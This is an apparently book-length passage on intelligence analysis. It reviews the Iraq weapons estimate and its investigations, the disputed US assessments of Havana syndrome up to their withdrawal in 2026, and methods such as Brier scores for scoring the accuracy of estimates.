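No American questioned Curveball about his claims before the war, because the foreign service refused to allow it. An American official met him in May 2000, but only for a medical check to see whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The official noticed that Curveball seemed to have a hangover, and was surprised that he spoke excellent English, since the foreign service had given his lack of English as a reason for refusing a meeting. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that parts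 of his behaviour were typical of a fabricator, though it thought much of his reporting was probably true.

Satellite pictures were also evidence against Curveball, because they showed a wall across the route that he said the trailers took. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. They trusted him because his technical descriptions were detailed and plausible, though an engineer could have described a workable laboratory that nobody had built. The estimate called him "credible". According to the Robb-Silberman commission, the word apparently referred only to the technical plausibility of his reports, but an ordinary reader would have taken it to mean that he was reliable.

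The Pentagon's service told the commission that it merely passed on Curveball's reports and that checking him was the analysts' job. But analysts could judge only whether his account was consistent and feasible, not whether he had worked where he said. After the invasion, CIA analysts went to Iraq and found that he had lost his government job in 1995 and had been abroad during an accident he claimed to have witnessed. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004. The Iraq Survey Group found that two trailers captured in 2003, which the CIA had called probable biological weapons plants, were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

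### Drones and a map of America

Analysts judged in the estimate that Iraq's small drones were "probably" for delivering biological agents. Only one human source had said so directly. The analysts relied mostly on Iraq's history, as it had admitted that before 1991 it tried to turn a MiG-21 fighter into an unmanned aircraft for germ warfare. They believed that an unmanned version of a training jet, the L-29, had replaced the MiG-21, and that the small drones had replaced the L-29.

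The head of Air Force intelligence dissented, arguing that the drones were mainly for reconnaissance, partly because they were so small. He noted that any drone could carry a biological agent, but said that was probably not why Iraq was building these. The public white paper left out his dissent. The Iraq Survey Group later agreed with him about reconnaissance. An Iraqi officer explained that the army had lost many generals on helicopter reconnaissance flights in the war with Iran and wanted a safer way to observe the enemy.

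Most agencies also worried that Iraq might use the drones against the United States, because an Iraqi buyer had ordered mapping software that covered the 50 states along with autopilots. The buyer said he had ordered the software by mistake. A CIA analyst thought he was lying, because the supplier's website did not offer the software on the same page as the autopilots. Then the analyst found that an earlier version of the site had offered them together. As the heads of the agencies met to approve the estimate, CIA analysts proposed softening the statement that the order "strongly" suggested an interest in American targets. Their concern reached George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, only after the meeting. He left the word in because the agencies had finished negotiating the text and nobody had confirmed the new information. President Bush warned publicly about the threat on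 7 October 2002. By March 2003, days before the invasion, the CIA was telling Congress that the order might have been inadvertent.

The agencies did better on missiles. They correctly judged that Iraq was developing missiles with ranges beyond the United Nations limit of 150 kilometres, though they wrongly thought it had kept some old Scuds. The commission suggested that sensors outside Iraq could answer some questions about missiles, whereas the purpose of a drone depended on what Iraqi officials intended.

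### Three investigations

The Senate Intelligence Committee reported on 9 July 2004, after about a year's work in which its staff interviewed more than 200 people. All 17 members, from both parties, agreed that most of the estimate's key judgements either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. Five days later a British committee led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, published its review of Britain's intelligence on Iraq. The Robb-Silberman commission reported to President Bush in March 2005. Its members included Henry Rowen, who had served on the Gates panel on missile threats.

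| | Senate committee | Robb-Silberman commission | Butler review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by | Party leaders in the Senate | President Bush | Tony Blair, the prime minister |
| Members | 17 senators | 9, from both parties | 5 senior officials and politicians |
| Time taken | About 13 months | About 13 months, with most of the work in the last 9 | About 5 months |
| How officials used the intelligence | Postponed to a later report | Excluded | Partly covered |

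Bush set up his commission partly to prevent Congress from creating its own, according to Colby and Baker. It had no power to compel testimony, and the White House limited it to reviewing the intelligence agencies' performance. Silberman promised the other members that he would resign if the government denied any of their requests for information. When the government seemed likely to withhold the president's daily intelligence briefings, he reminded officials of this promise, and they let a small group of commissioners read the relevant articles. Baker was the commission's general counsel, so this favourable account of its independence comes from an insider. But the commission criticised the briefings harshly. It found that their headlines left no room for doubt, and that repeated articles based on the same source gave the impression of fresh confirmation.

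The commission's staff, mostly current or former intelligence professionals along with some lawyers, read thousands of documents and interviewed hundreds of people. They could also compare the estimate with the Iraq Survey Group's final findings, which the Senate committee and Butler had not had, so the commission could combine a process review with an outcome review. It concluded both that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements and that they had handled the evidence badly.

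Butler's remit allowed him to compare the intelligence with what the British government had told the public. His committee thought that British analysts had been right to consider a nuclear use for the tubes and suitably cautious about it in their secret assessments. However, the dossier the government published in September 2002 did not mention that Iraq would have had to re-engineer the tubes substantially to use them in centrifuges. This made the nuclear explanation look stronger than the analysts thought it was. A reviewer who could examine only the secret papers, or only the dossier, would not have found the omission.

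### Stacked assumptions and outvoted experts

The Robb-Silberman commission used the word "layering" for building one judgement on another without passing on the doubts about the earlier one. The drone argument shows how much this can matter. Suppose analysts thought there was a 70 percent chance that the L-29 was meant for biological weapons and, if it was, a 70 percent chance that the small drones had inherited this purpose. An argument that depended on both steps would have only a 49 percent chance of being right, which is too low to justify the word "probably".

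Doubt also disappeared when analysts used evidence about one kind of weapon to judge another. An expert on chemical weapons told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. The estimate then put Iraq's stockpile at up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. Readers would have had no reason to suspect that an unreliable source on biological weapons had made analysts more confident about chemical ones.

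The commission thought the agencies gave too little weight to expertise when they combined their views. The Energy Department knew the most about centrifuges, but the estimate treated its view as just one among several. A joint committee of nuclear specialists might have clarified the dispute, but it did not manage to meet to discuss the tubes in the weeks before the estimate. The agencies were in a hurry because a senator had asked on 9 September for an estimate within three weeks. The Senate committee's chairman had made a related request in July, but the CIA's congressional office never passed it to the officers responsible for such estimates. The commission nevertheless concluded that the deadline had not substantially changed the judgements.

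The Army's center was the designated expert on rockets, so deferring to the experts would not have solved the problem. It would have been better to ask the center's analysts whether they had compared the tubes with the Iraqi rocket. Someone without special knowledge could have asked this, but nobody seems to have insisted on an answer.

A shortage of specialists made such mistakes more likely. The Intelligence Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the director of central intelligence, described the shortage in a secret study, *The State of Science and Technology Analysis in the Intelligence Community* (2004), which the CIA released in 2018. The board found that the agencies often had only one analyst with technical expertise in a given subject. With nobody to suggest a different starting assumption, such an analyst could easily treat a guess as fact and never request the evidence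 that would disprove it.

The board recommended bringing in leading scientists from companies and laboratories for about two years each. They would then keep their clearances and remain available for advice. The board also wanted independent teams to analyse the same question, and proposed that analysts practise by reworking controversial recent cases from different assumptions. It thought the agencies needed only a modest increase in technical analysts, perhaps several dozen. The agencies had already adopted aims similar to many of these in 1999, after a review by the president's advisory board, but had not pursued them aggressively enough.

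More experts might have caught the error about the rockets, but the government already had good centrifuge experts in 2002, and they lost the argument. The board's proposal for competing analyses addresses this problem better than its proposal for more scientists, provided someone has to explain why the teams disagree. The Robb-Silberman commission also favoured competing teams, but warned against always having them argue for a more threatening view, a fault it saw in Team B.

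### Was there political pressure?

The commission found no evidence that any analyst had changed a judgement under political pressure. Every analyst it asked denied doing so, and the CIA's ombudsman had reached the same conclusion after confidential interviews in 2003. The commission thought it legitimate for officials to question analysts repeatedly, even because they disliked the answers. Foreign governments that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, so pressure from the White House probably did not create the belief.

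The Senate committee also reported in 2004 that it had found no evidence of officials coercing analysts. Three of its Democrats, led by Jay Rockefeller, objected in a separate statement that the ombudsman had described the administration's "hammering" on Iraq as harder than anything he had seen in 32 years at the agency. Both sides could be right, because the committee had looked for officials who tried to make analysts change a conclusion, while Rockefeller was describing conditions that made some conclusions hard to express.

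The commission's own evidence partly supports Rockefeller. The CIA's weapons analysts described managers who rewarded work that fitted the consensus and discouraged work that didn't. The Energy Department analyst who helped negotiate the estimate denied any pressure but admitted that "DOE didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. A former senior intelligence officer said the department's position had "made sense politically but not substantively". Interviews are a poor way to detect this kind of influence, because people may adjust a judgement to suit their surroundings without noticing, and those who do notice have good reason to deny it.

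The commission argued that conformity was not unique to Iraq. In an April 2004 survey, 17 percent of the CIA's weapons analysts said that some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones, compared with 23 percent across the agency's analytical directorate. But the survey is weak evidence about the autumn of 2002, because it took place a year after the invasion, when analysts knew that the search for weapons had gone badly.

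The Senate committee, now controlled by Democrats, finally reported on officials' use of the intelligence in June 2008. It found that the intelligence had generally supported the administration's public statements about Iraq's nuclear programme, but that officials had not mentioned that the agencies disagreed substantially. It also found that the intelligence had not supported claims of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda. The committee approved the report by 10 votes to 5, whereas it had been unanimous in 2004. Paul Pillar, the former Near East officer, had by then argued publicly that the administration used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made.

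### Jervis's objection

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, criticised all three investigations in 2006. The CIA had once chosen him to find out why it had failed to foresee the fall of the Shah of Iran, and *The Future of Intelligence* (Immerman, Betts and colleagues, 2023) describes him as the most respected American scholar of the subject. He objected to the reviewers' assumption that a wrong answer must have come from a bad method. They found that analysts had relied on prior beliefs and explained away contrary reports, and concluded that these habits had caused the failure. But analysts do the same when they turn out to be right. To show that a habit causes errors, a reviewer would need to find it more often in failures than in successes.

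Jervis accepted that the analysts had made mistakes, above all in being too certain. He thought better work would have produced a more cautious estimate but probably not the opposite conclusion. Iraq had used chemical weapons, hidden a nuclear programme and obstructed inspectors for years. Few people imagined that Saddam Hussein would destroy his weapons and then behave as though he still had them.

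The Robb-Silberman commission conceded much of this. It wrote that a serious study of Saddam's political situation would more likely than not have led to the same conclusion. It also attributed the agencies' better performance on missiles than on drones to better evidence rather than better reasoning, which fits Jervis's argument. The commission did examine some successes, including the agencies' work on Libya's weapons, but it made no systematic comparison.

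His objection is much weaker for the tubes. Analysts could have matched them to a rocket Iraq had declared six years earlier by using a measurement another department had already circulated, without guessing what Saddam was thinking. A reviewer with no knowledge of what happened after the invasion could have found this mistake in the files. The same reviewer could have found that nobody recalled the fabricator's report, and that the estimate did not disclose how heavily it depended on Curveball.

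### New rules and the evidence that they worked

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004, before the Robb-Silberman commission had reported. The law was mainly a response to the investigation of the attacks of 11 September 2001. It created the post of director of national intelligence and required the agencies to use alternative analysis and to have someone check the quality and objectivity of their work. Bush endorsed 70 of the commission's 74 recommendations in June 2005. Colby and Baker think the commission's greatest influence was on how officials carried out the law, partly because several of its senior staff moved into government jobs.

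The mistakes about Iraq led directly to some changes. In September 2004 the CIA began giving analysts fuller descriptions of its human sources, so they could better judge how far to trust a report. The National Intelligence Council introduced its check on the sources behind each estimate. It also included the human intelligence services in the drafting from the beginning, so that someone who knew about a fabricator would be taking part. In 2007 the director of national intelligence issued the first version of Directive 203, which set analytic standards.

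The new director did not end the rivalry among the agencies. Immerman and colleagues recount that senior intelligence officials had resisted creating the post, and that its first holder competed with the head of the CIA. Relations improved under their successors, but cooperation was still incomplete in 2023.

Better procedures are easier to document than better judgements. The 2007 estimate on Iran explained its terms and confidence levels far more carefully than the Iraq estimate had. This shows that analysts had changed how they wrote, but not that they had become more accurate. The annual marks for analytic quality can't show this either, because they leave out accuracy. The CIA was also slow to correct old judgements. By March 2005 its analysts agreed that the tubes had most likely been for rockets, but the agency had still not published a reassessment.

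## Havana syndrome and the question of a directed-energy weapon

"Havana syndrome" is the popular name for symptoms that hundreds of American officials have reported since 2016. In 2023 the US intelligence agencies judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible. A House subcommittee criticised that judgement in 2024, and in June 2026 the office that had issued it withdrew it. Nobody has had a way to check the US assessments comparable to the search of Iraq after the 2003 invasion, when inspectors could look for the weapons that analysts had described. The public evidence still doesn't show whether anyone has used the suspected directed-energy weapon, or whether a working one exists.

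### The symptoms and the suspected device

Staff at the US embassy in Havana began reporting the symptoms in late 2016, and staff at the consulate in Guangzhou, China, began reporting them in 2017. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Illness in U.S. Government Employees and Their Families* (2020) describes the most distinctive cases. A person suddenly heard a loud sound or felt intense pressure in the head, often with ear pain. The sound or pressure seemed to come from a particular direction, and the person noticed it only in one spot. Some people then had dizziness, headaches and trouble thinking for months or years. Other staff had only the long-term symptoms, which many ordinary illnesses also cause. The government calls all these reports "anomalous health incidents".

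The main suspect is a device that emits radio-frequency energy, such as microwaves, in short pulses. The IC Experts Panel, a group of scientists, doctors and engineers who advised the intelligence agencies in 2022, listed what such a device would need to do:

- produce the pulses from a source small enough to hide;
- send them as far as the victim;
- get the energy into the victim's body;
- cause a biological effect there;
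- produce the symptoms that patients report.

The directed-energy theory requires a source that can produce the pulses, a way for them to reach a person, and an effect on that person that matches the reported symptoms. It fails if any one of these is impossible. The panel thought that suitable sources existed, and that the pulses could travel tens to hundreds of metres through air and, with some loss, through most building materials. It had less evidence about their effects on people. Experiments on cells and tissues had disturbed the relevant biological systems, and people exposed by accident had described sensations similar to those in the reported cases, but there was little systematic research on humans.

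The National Academies committee adds in an appendix that pulses acting on the balance organs could produce false sensations, such as the feeling of moving in physically impossible ways, and that people might describe the same pulse differently. Varied accounts therefore don't rule out a common cause, but the theory is hard to test against symptoms because so many different accounts would fit it.

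### Two scientific panels

The State Department asked for the National Academies study. In December 2020 the study's committee concluded that directed, pulsed radio-frequency energy was the most plausible mechanism it had considered, especially for the cases that began suddenly. The most plausible mechanism it considered could still be improbable. The committee thought insecticide poisoning unlikely and the Zika virus highly unlikely, and said psychological factors might contribute to some cases. It had not seen individual patients' health records, and only about a third of its members had security clearances, according to Microwave News.

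The CIA took the opposite view in an interim assessment in January 2022, concluding that a foreign country was probably not responsible. The expert panel reported weeks later. All its members had top-secret clearances, and they received more than 1,000 classified documents, dozens of briefings and some patients' medical records. They found that pulsed electromagnetic energy "plausibly explains the core characteristics" of the incidents. Ultrasound could explain them too, but only from close by, and psychological and social factors could not explain them alone. Samples from a few patients had shown early, short-lived signs of injury to nerve cells.

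The panel did not ask whether a foreign government was involved. It concentrated on the incidents that were hardest to explain, and one of its four "core characteristics" was the absence of any known medical or environmental cause. This was a sensible way to look for a mechanism, but it does not show how many of the reported incidents such a mechanism might explain. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, chaired both panels, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation.

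### "Very unlikely"

The National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents*, an Intelligence Community Assessment from March 2023, gives the judgements of seven intelligence agencies. They had looked for signs of a foreign actor, for a weapon that could cause the symptoms, and for medical evidence of a common injury. The published summary gives their confidence on each question but doesn't name the agencies.

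| Question | Majority | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Was a foreign adversary responsible, taking everything together? | Five: very unlikely (two with moderate-to-high confidence, three with moderate) | Two: unlikely, with low confidence |
| Did intelligence and investigations point to an adversary? | Five: very unlikely (two moderate-to-high, three moderate) | One: unlikely, with low confidence; one abstained |
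| Did a weapon or other deliberate mechanism cause the symptoms? | Five: very unlikely (two high, three moderate) | Two: unlikely, with low confidence |
| Did medical analysis point away from an adversary? | Five: yes, with moderate confidence | One: low confidence; one abstained |
| Were illness, existing conditions and surroundings the probable causes? | Six: yes (three high, three moderate) | One: low confidence |

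The majority had substantial evidence. Investigators had examined hundreds of incidents, looking for suspicious people nearby and for patterns among those affected. In some important cases they had comprehensive information about the place and still found no hostile activity. *CIA, Pentagon investigated secret 'Havana syndrome' device in Norway*, a February 2026 Washington Post article by Strobel and Nakashima, reports that American agencies had also intercepted conversations in which adversaries expressed surprise at the incidents and denied involvement. William Burns, then the CIA's director, at first expected the evidence to implicate Russia and changed his mind only gradually, which counts against the idea that he wanted a negative answer from the start.

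One of the doubting agencies noted that American intelligence had failed to detect some of what adversaries do. Two agencies considered radio-frequency energy a plausible cause, partly because of the expert panel. The published summary cites the panel only to explain these two agencies' doubts, and does not explain why the other five gave the panel's findings less weight. Relman later complained that the agencies had "essentially ignored" the panel's work.

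The agencies said they would revisit the judgement if doctors identified a syndrome linked to the affected staff, or if someone found a specific device that caused the reported effects and that an adversary had deployed at the time of the incidents.

### Two agencies move

The National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025) appeared on 10 January 2025, ten days before President Biden left office. Five agencies kept their earlier judgement but made it more precise, calling it very unlikely that a foreign actor had used a novel weapon against even a small subset of the staff. The 2023 wording, about responsibility for "the reported AHIs", had allowed for a few real attacks among many false alarms.

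The other two agencies changed their judgments because of new reports of progress in foreign directed-energy research. One now saw a "roughly even chance" that a foreign actor had used a novel weapon or prototype to harm a small number of people. The other saw the same chance that a foreign actor had developed such a device, but still thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in the reported incidents. Both had low confidence. The Washington Times (2026) later confused developing a weapon with using one when it reported that both agencies put the chance of foreign responsibility at roughly even.

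Sources told Strobel and Nakashima that the two were the National Security Agency and the National Ground Intelligence Center, the Army centre whose analysts had misjudged Iraq's rockets. The public summary does not reveal which of them took which position.

All seven agreed that years of collection had produced no compelling intelligence tying a foreign actor to any particular incident. They also agreed that they could not rule out a few attacks, because they had not been able to examine every location. Analysts who were new to the subject helped them work out four ways in which the judgement could be wrong:

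- a covert operation had escaped detection;
- an adversary had made a scientific breakthrough by ignoring Western scientific and ethical standards;
- important symptoms were hidden among more common ones;
- early incidents with natural causes had inspired an adversary to build a device for harassment.

### What the medical studies can show

The medical evidence had shifted over time. A 2019 study in *JAMA*, which Microwave News' *Moscow embassy* quotes, found significant differences in the brain scans of staff who had served in Havana. According to the January 2025 assessment, work published in 2024 by researchers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) supported earlier findings that the patients had no consistent set of physical injuries. One agency abstained on this point.

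Such studies could miss hidden symptoms because they usually compare group averages. Suppose 8 of 80 patients have an injury that lowers their score on a balance test by 20 points, while the other 72 are no different from healthy people. The group's average would fall by only two points, which ordinary variation between people could easily hide. A negative result is therefore good evidence against an injury in most patients, but weak evidence against an injury in a few.

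Researchers could avoid this problem by studying only the patients whose symptoms began suddenly. A campaigner for patients did something similar and claims in a blog post, *Much Awaited Memo from Tulsi Gabbard, But No New IC Assessment* (2026), to have found reduced connectivity in part of the patients' brains. But choosing a subgroup after collecting the data makes it easier to find a difference that is due to chance, so someone would need to repeat the result with new patients. Another difficulty is that doctors examined some patients long after their symptoms began, when any temporary sign of injury might have disappeared.

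The assessment relied only on published research. American laboratories were testing whether radio-frequency signals could harm living things. Most of their results had shown no harm, but a few recent, limited studies had given mixed preliminary results. The agencies left these studies out until the laboratories finished and published them. This kept out unreliable early findings, but also some of the newest evidence on the question that had divided the agencies.

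### The House subcommittee's review

The House Intelligence Committee's CIA subcommittee had condemned the 2023 assessment before the update appeared. Its Republican chairman, Rick Crawford, opened a formal investigation in February 2024 and published an interim report that December (Crawford (2024), in *Investigating the Intelligence Community’s Conclusions on Anomalous Health Incidents*). His staff held 48 interviews, 11 of them transcribed, and read more than 5,000 pages from four intelligence agencies, over 2,500 from another part of the Defense Department and more than 3,400 from whistleblowers. They also questioned the heads of the main agencies.

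Crawford complained that the agencies had delayed documents, obstructed testimony and blacked out so much of some records that nobody could tell what they were about. The committee subpoenaed the National Security Agency in May 2024. He wrote that the subcommittee could not finish its report because the agencies were still withholding material.

Crawford mainly charged that the 2023 assessment "lacked analytic integrity" and that the agencies had produced it in a highly irregular way. He suggested officials had rushed to present a consensus, and said some people had impeded efforts to collect evidence that might have resolved disagreements. The unclassified report gives no example of a source analysts misused or a report they left out, and it does not compare the assessment with the official analytic standards. Crawford said a classified report would explain his reasons, but until outsiders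 can see it, they can't tell whether he found serious breaches.

Crawford also rejected the answer, writing that he was "convinced" a foreign adversary was behind some of the incidents. Some of his arguments are weak. He reasoned that intelligence staff undergo psychological testing before they get clearances, so medical, environmental or social factors could not fully explain their symptoms. But people who pass such tests can still have migraines, inner-ear disease or reactions to stress. He also inferred from the agencies' lack of cooperation that there "must be something" they wanted to hide from Congress. But agencies withhold records for many reasons, such as protecting sources, and they had also refused to cooperate with GAO's 1996 audit of the missile estimate.

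The agencies repeated their main judgement five weeks later, in the January 2025 update. Its public summary discusses alternatives and gives the dissenting agencies' views, but does not answer Crawford's charges. Crawford and the full committee's chairman, Mike Turner, rejected the update the same day. "Bad process breeds bad conclusions," Crawford said in the House Intelligence Committee's *Turner and Crawford Respond to Biden Administration Covering Up Truth* (2025).

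Sen. Mark Warner, the Senate Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, was more guarded. In his office's *Sen. Warner on Anomalous Health Incidents (AHI) Update* (2025), he promised that the committee would keep giving priority to patients' care and said he wanted the agencies to identify the cause. He said an attack would require a forceful response "if in fact" a foreign adversary was responsible, but he did not claim that one had happened.

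### Two devices

News of two actual devices changed the debate in early 2026. Strobel and Nakashima reported that in 2024 a Norwegian government scientist built a machine that emitted strong microwave pulses, tested it on himself in the hope of proving such devices harmless, and developed neurological symptoms. He had been a leading sceptic, so expectation is unlikely to explain his symptoms. But he was one person, he knew when the machine was on, and one of the reporters' sources said his symptoms differed from those of a classic case.

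The Pentagon acquired the other device through an undercover purchase at the end of the Biden administration. *Pentagon bought device through undercover operation*, a CNN report by Lillis, Bertrand and colleagues, says that Homeland Security agents paid an eight-figure sum for it with Pentagon money. The device produced pulsed radio waves, contained some Russian parts and could fit in a backpack. The Pentagon had been testing it for more than a year and had briefed both intelligence committees, but some officials doubted that it was connected to the incidents. Cowan's 2026 blog post, *The CIA Said the Science Behind Havana Syndrome Didn’t Exist*, relays a claim from the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the sellers were a Russian criminal network and that the military had tested the device on animals.

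A portable device would weaken the sceptics' argument that such a weapon is science fiction. But it would meet the condition the agencies set in 2023 only if tests showed that it caused the reported effects and investigators established that an adversary had deployed it during the incidents. No public evidence yet shows either.

Journalists have tried to supply the missing evidence of a link to Russia. Michael Rey and Oriana Zill de Granados, two *60 Minutes* producers, argue in a book published in October 2026 that Russian agents carried out the attacks. The New York Times' *The mystery of the 'Havana Syndrome'* (2026) calls the book the strongest case yet. According to iefimerida's *«Σαν να με χτυπούσαν με ρόπαλο στο κεφάλι»*, a Greek summary of a Guardian article, the victims in the main cases worked on matters involving Russian interests, and new evidence links Russian agents' phones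 to the incidents.

That pattern would appear if Russia were choosing its targets. But officers who work on Russia also have more reason to suspect it when they fall ill, so they may be more likely to report an odd headache as an attack. A fair test would check how often Russian agents were near similar American staff who reported nothing. The government may be able to run this test, since it has hired Anomaly 6, a phone-tracking company, for a task force on the syndrome (Biddle (2026), in *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies*).

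### The withdrawal

At a hearing in March 2026, Crawford, by then chairman of the full House committee, asked the heads of the agencies whether the 2025 assessment should be retracted. Global News' *‘Havana syndrome’ report doubting foreign role was flawed* reported that Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said yes, as did the heads of the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. John Ratcliffe of the CIA deferred to Gabbard, whose office was reviewing the matter. The article nevertheless described the agency heads' agreement as unanimous.

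Gabbard's office withdrew both assessments in a memo dated 11 June, shortly before she left her post. Lillis (2026), in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’*, and The Washington Times reported its main charges. In the memo, the office accused analysts of leaving out intelligence that contradicted their conclusions, misdescribing sources, suppressing alternative views and restricting collection to protect a judgement based on an absence of evidence. It also criticised them for relying on an "ethically flawed" medical study without mentioning criticism of it. According to the campaigner's blog post, this was the NIH work. NIH had ended that research in August 2024 after an internal inquiry found that people had been pressured into taking part, though not by NIH researchers. Such pressure is a serious wrong, but it does not show that the scans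 were misread.

These charges concern process. When Gabbard's office withdrew the assessments, it removed the official judgement that an attack was very unlikely, but it did not officially conclude that one had occurred. According to the campaigner's post, the memo promised a corrected assessment but gave no date, and it did not recall the 2022 panel's report. A 2024 Canadian government report, which found no malicious foreign act, had cited the American judgement alongside work by Canada's own task force and outside experts.

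Parts of the government now treat directed energy as a working assumption. *Havana Syndrome Needs Laws With Teeth* (2026) reports that in July the Pentagon renamed its investigators the Directed Energy Bio-Effects Cross-Functional Team and said it had paid nearly $3 million to affected staff. The payments don't show what caused the injuries, since Biden's officials had also considered them real and deserving of compensation while doubting that Russia was behind them. New suspected cases continue to appear. In October, Blick's *Mysteriöses Havanna-Syndrom* relayed a journalist's report that a military hospital near Washington had treated at least six since the summer. The hospital had not confirmed this.

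### Auditing a finding that nothing happened

The memo's complaint about "absence of evidence" is too sweeping, because finding nothing can be good evidence if the search was good. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 30 percent chance that a foreign service attacked at least some of the staff, and assumes that investigators would find no traces if there was no attack. If investigators had an 80 percent chance of finding traces of a real attack, finding none lowers the probability of an attack to about 8 percent. If they had only a 20 percent chance, it falls only to about 26 percent. On the official scale, 8 percent is "very unlikely" and 26 percent is "unlikely". The agency that dissented in 2023 because adversaries sometimes escape detection could therefore have agreed with the majority about every report in the file and still reached a different judgement.

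An auditor of a negative finding should first examine the search, including how many sites investigators reached, how soon they got there, and whether their instruments could have detected a pulse. The auditor should also check how often the same agencies had noticed other covert operations that later came to light. The memo's most damaging charge, if true, is that officials restricted collection, because the lack of evidence would then be far less informative. The 2023 assessment describes a broad search over hundreds of incidents. Both claims could be partly true if investigators looked hard for suspicious people but less hard for foreign weapons research.

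Crawford criticized both the assessment's method and its conclusion, whereas the senators who examined Team B had declined to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. A reviewer who thinks a conclusion is wrong has a strong motive to look for evidence that others ignored, and may find it. But Crawford also recommended that the agencies publish a new assessment identifying the cause of the incidents and "any perpetrator(s)". Analysts who receive that recommendation from the chairman of their oversight committee know what he believes, just as analysts in 2002 knew what the White House believed about Iraq. If a new assessment blames Russia, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the analysts changed their conclusion because of new evidence or because of pressure.

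The charge that analysts excluded contrary intelligence is easier to settle. An auditor could list the reports in question, check which ones the drafters had before 1 March 2023, and read what the drafters wrote about each. Auditors should produce the same list whether or not they believe the attacks happened.

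## Scoring many estimates at once

An audit of the files on Havana syndrome could show whether analysts mishandled that evidence, but not how often the agencies are right. A reviewer can measure that only by collecting many past judgements, including forgotten ones, and comparing them with what happened. US intelligence officials tried this in the 1950s and gave up after about seven years. Researchers have since found better methods, but have used them far more on political forecasts than on secret estimates of technology.

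### The CIA's validity studies

In the early 1950s, a "post-mortem" was a list of gaps in the agencies' information, not an investigation of a failure. The agencies wrote one after finishing an estimate so that collectors and researchers could fill the gaps. They had written more than 50 by the end of 1954, but none assessed whether the estimate was right. In April 1955 the committee of agency heads agreed to add a second review, called a validity study, which would compare the estimate with events, usually six months to a year later.

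Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, and his deputy, Abbot Smith, led the work. By 1962 the agencies had completed about 150 studies covering more than 200 estimates. Most had a summary of a page or two, which classed judgements as valid, flawed or not yet possible to check. Most of the studies concluded that the main judgements had held up. But the studies gave no percentages and seem to have had no common definition of "valid", and the agencies were reviewing their own estimates.

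The studies could still be frank about errors. A 1957 study admitted that an estimate had been wrong to give slightly better than even odds of a settlement in Algeria within a year. Smith's 1958 study of more than 80 estimates on the Soviet Union found "three truly serious" errors, all political, and attributed them to the analysts' reluctance to believe that the Soviet bloc could change. The agencies had too little new evidence to tell whether their estimates on Soviet guided missiles were right. Kent recalled that the studies worked best on measurable things, such as the date a weapon entered service, though even then someone had to find out the actual date.

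Kent later wrote that his office was dismayed by its failure to do the studies more convincingly and "much relieved" when they gradually stopped. Smith explained why the studies were difficult in a secret 1969 article. A full tally would have to cover about 25,000 judgements, many hedged or conditional. Others were so easy to get right that a high score would mean little, and in some cases American policy had changed the outcome.

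Later attempts were sporadic. A 1972 review of the estimates from 1967 found that judgements about weapons a country already had proved largely accurate, while forecasts of specific future weapons were sometimes accurate and sometimes very wrong. Officials who kept a running score of one year's political estimates in the 1970s found that half the events were never resolved. Participants at a 1980 seminar heard that an older study had rated general political estimates 75 to 80 percent right and technical ones "adequate", but such figures mean little without a definition of "right".

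In 2016 Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, said the agency tracked its judgements, and likened the results to baseball fielding percentages, usually well above 90 percent, rather than batting averages, which are nearer 30 percent. By then the office of the director of national intelligence was also checking the accuracy of some key judgements, although according to Riehle's later account, its graders left accuracy out of their marks. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that most intelligence organisations did not routinely track their accuracy.

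### How a score works

The usual measure is the Brier score. A scorer writes each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts it from the forecast probability, squares the difference and averages the squares:

B = (1/N) × Σ(f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is a forecast probability and o is the outcome. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

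An analyst might make these five invented forecasts about what a rival will do within a year:

| Forecast event | Probability | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests a new rocket engine | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Launches a radar satellite | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Flies a new missile | 80% | No | 0.64 |
| Opens a second enrichment plant | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Puts a laser weapon on a ship | 20% | No | 0.04 |

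The squared errors add up to 0.80, so the Brier score is 0.16. If the analyst had said 100 percent and 0 percent instead, the missile estimate alone would have added 1 to the total, and the score would have been worse, at 0.20.

Analysts cannot expect to improve their scores by exaggerating their confidence. An analyst who believes an event is 70 percent likely, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she claims to be certain, her expected score worsens to 0.30.

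The score combines two skills. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) give the example of a meteorologist who predicts a 10 percent chance of rain every day in a place where it rains one day in ten. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide on which days to carry an umbrella.

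Scorers can separate the two skills by grouping forecasts with the same probability:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

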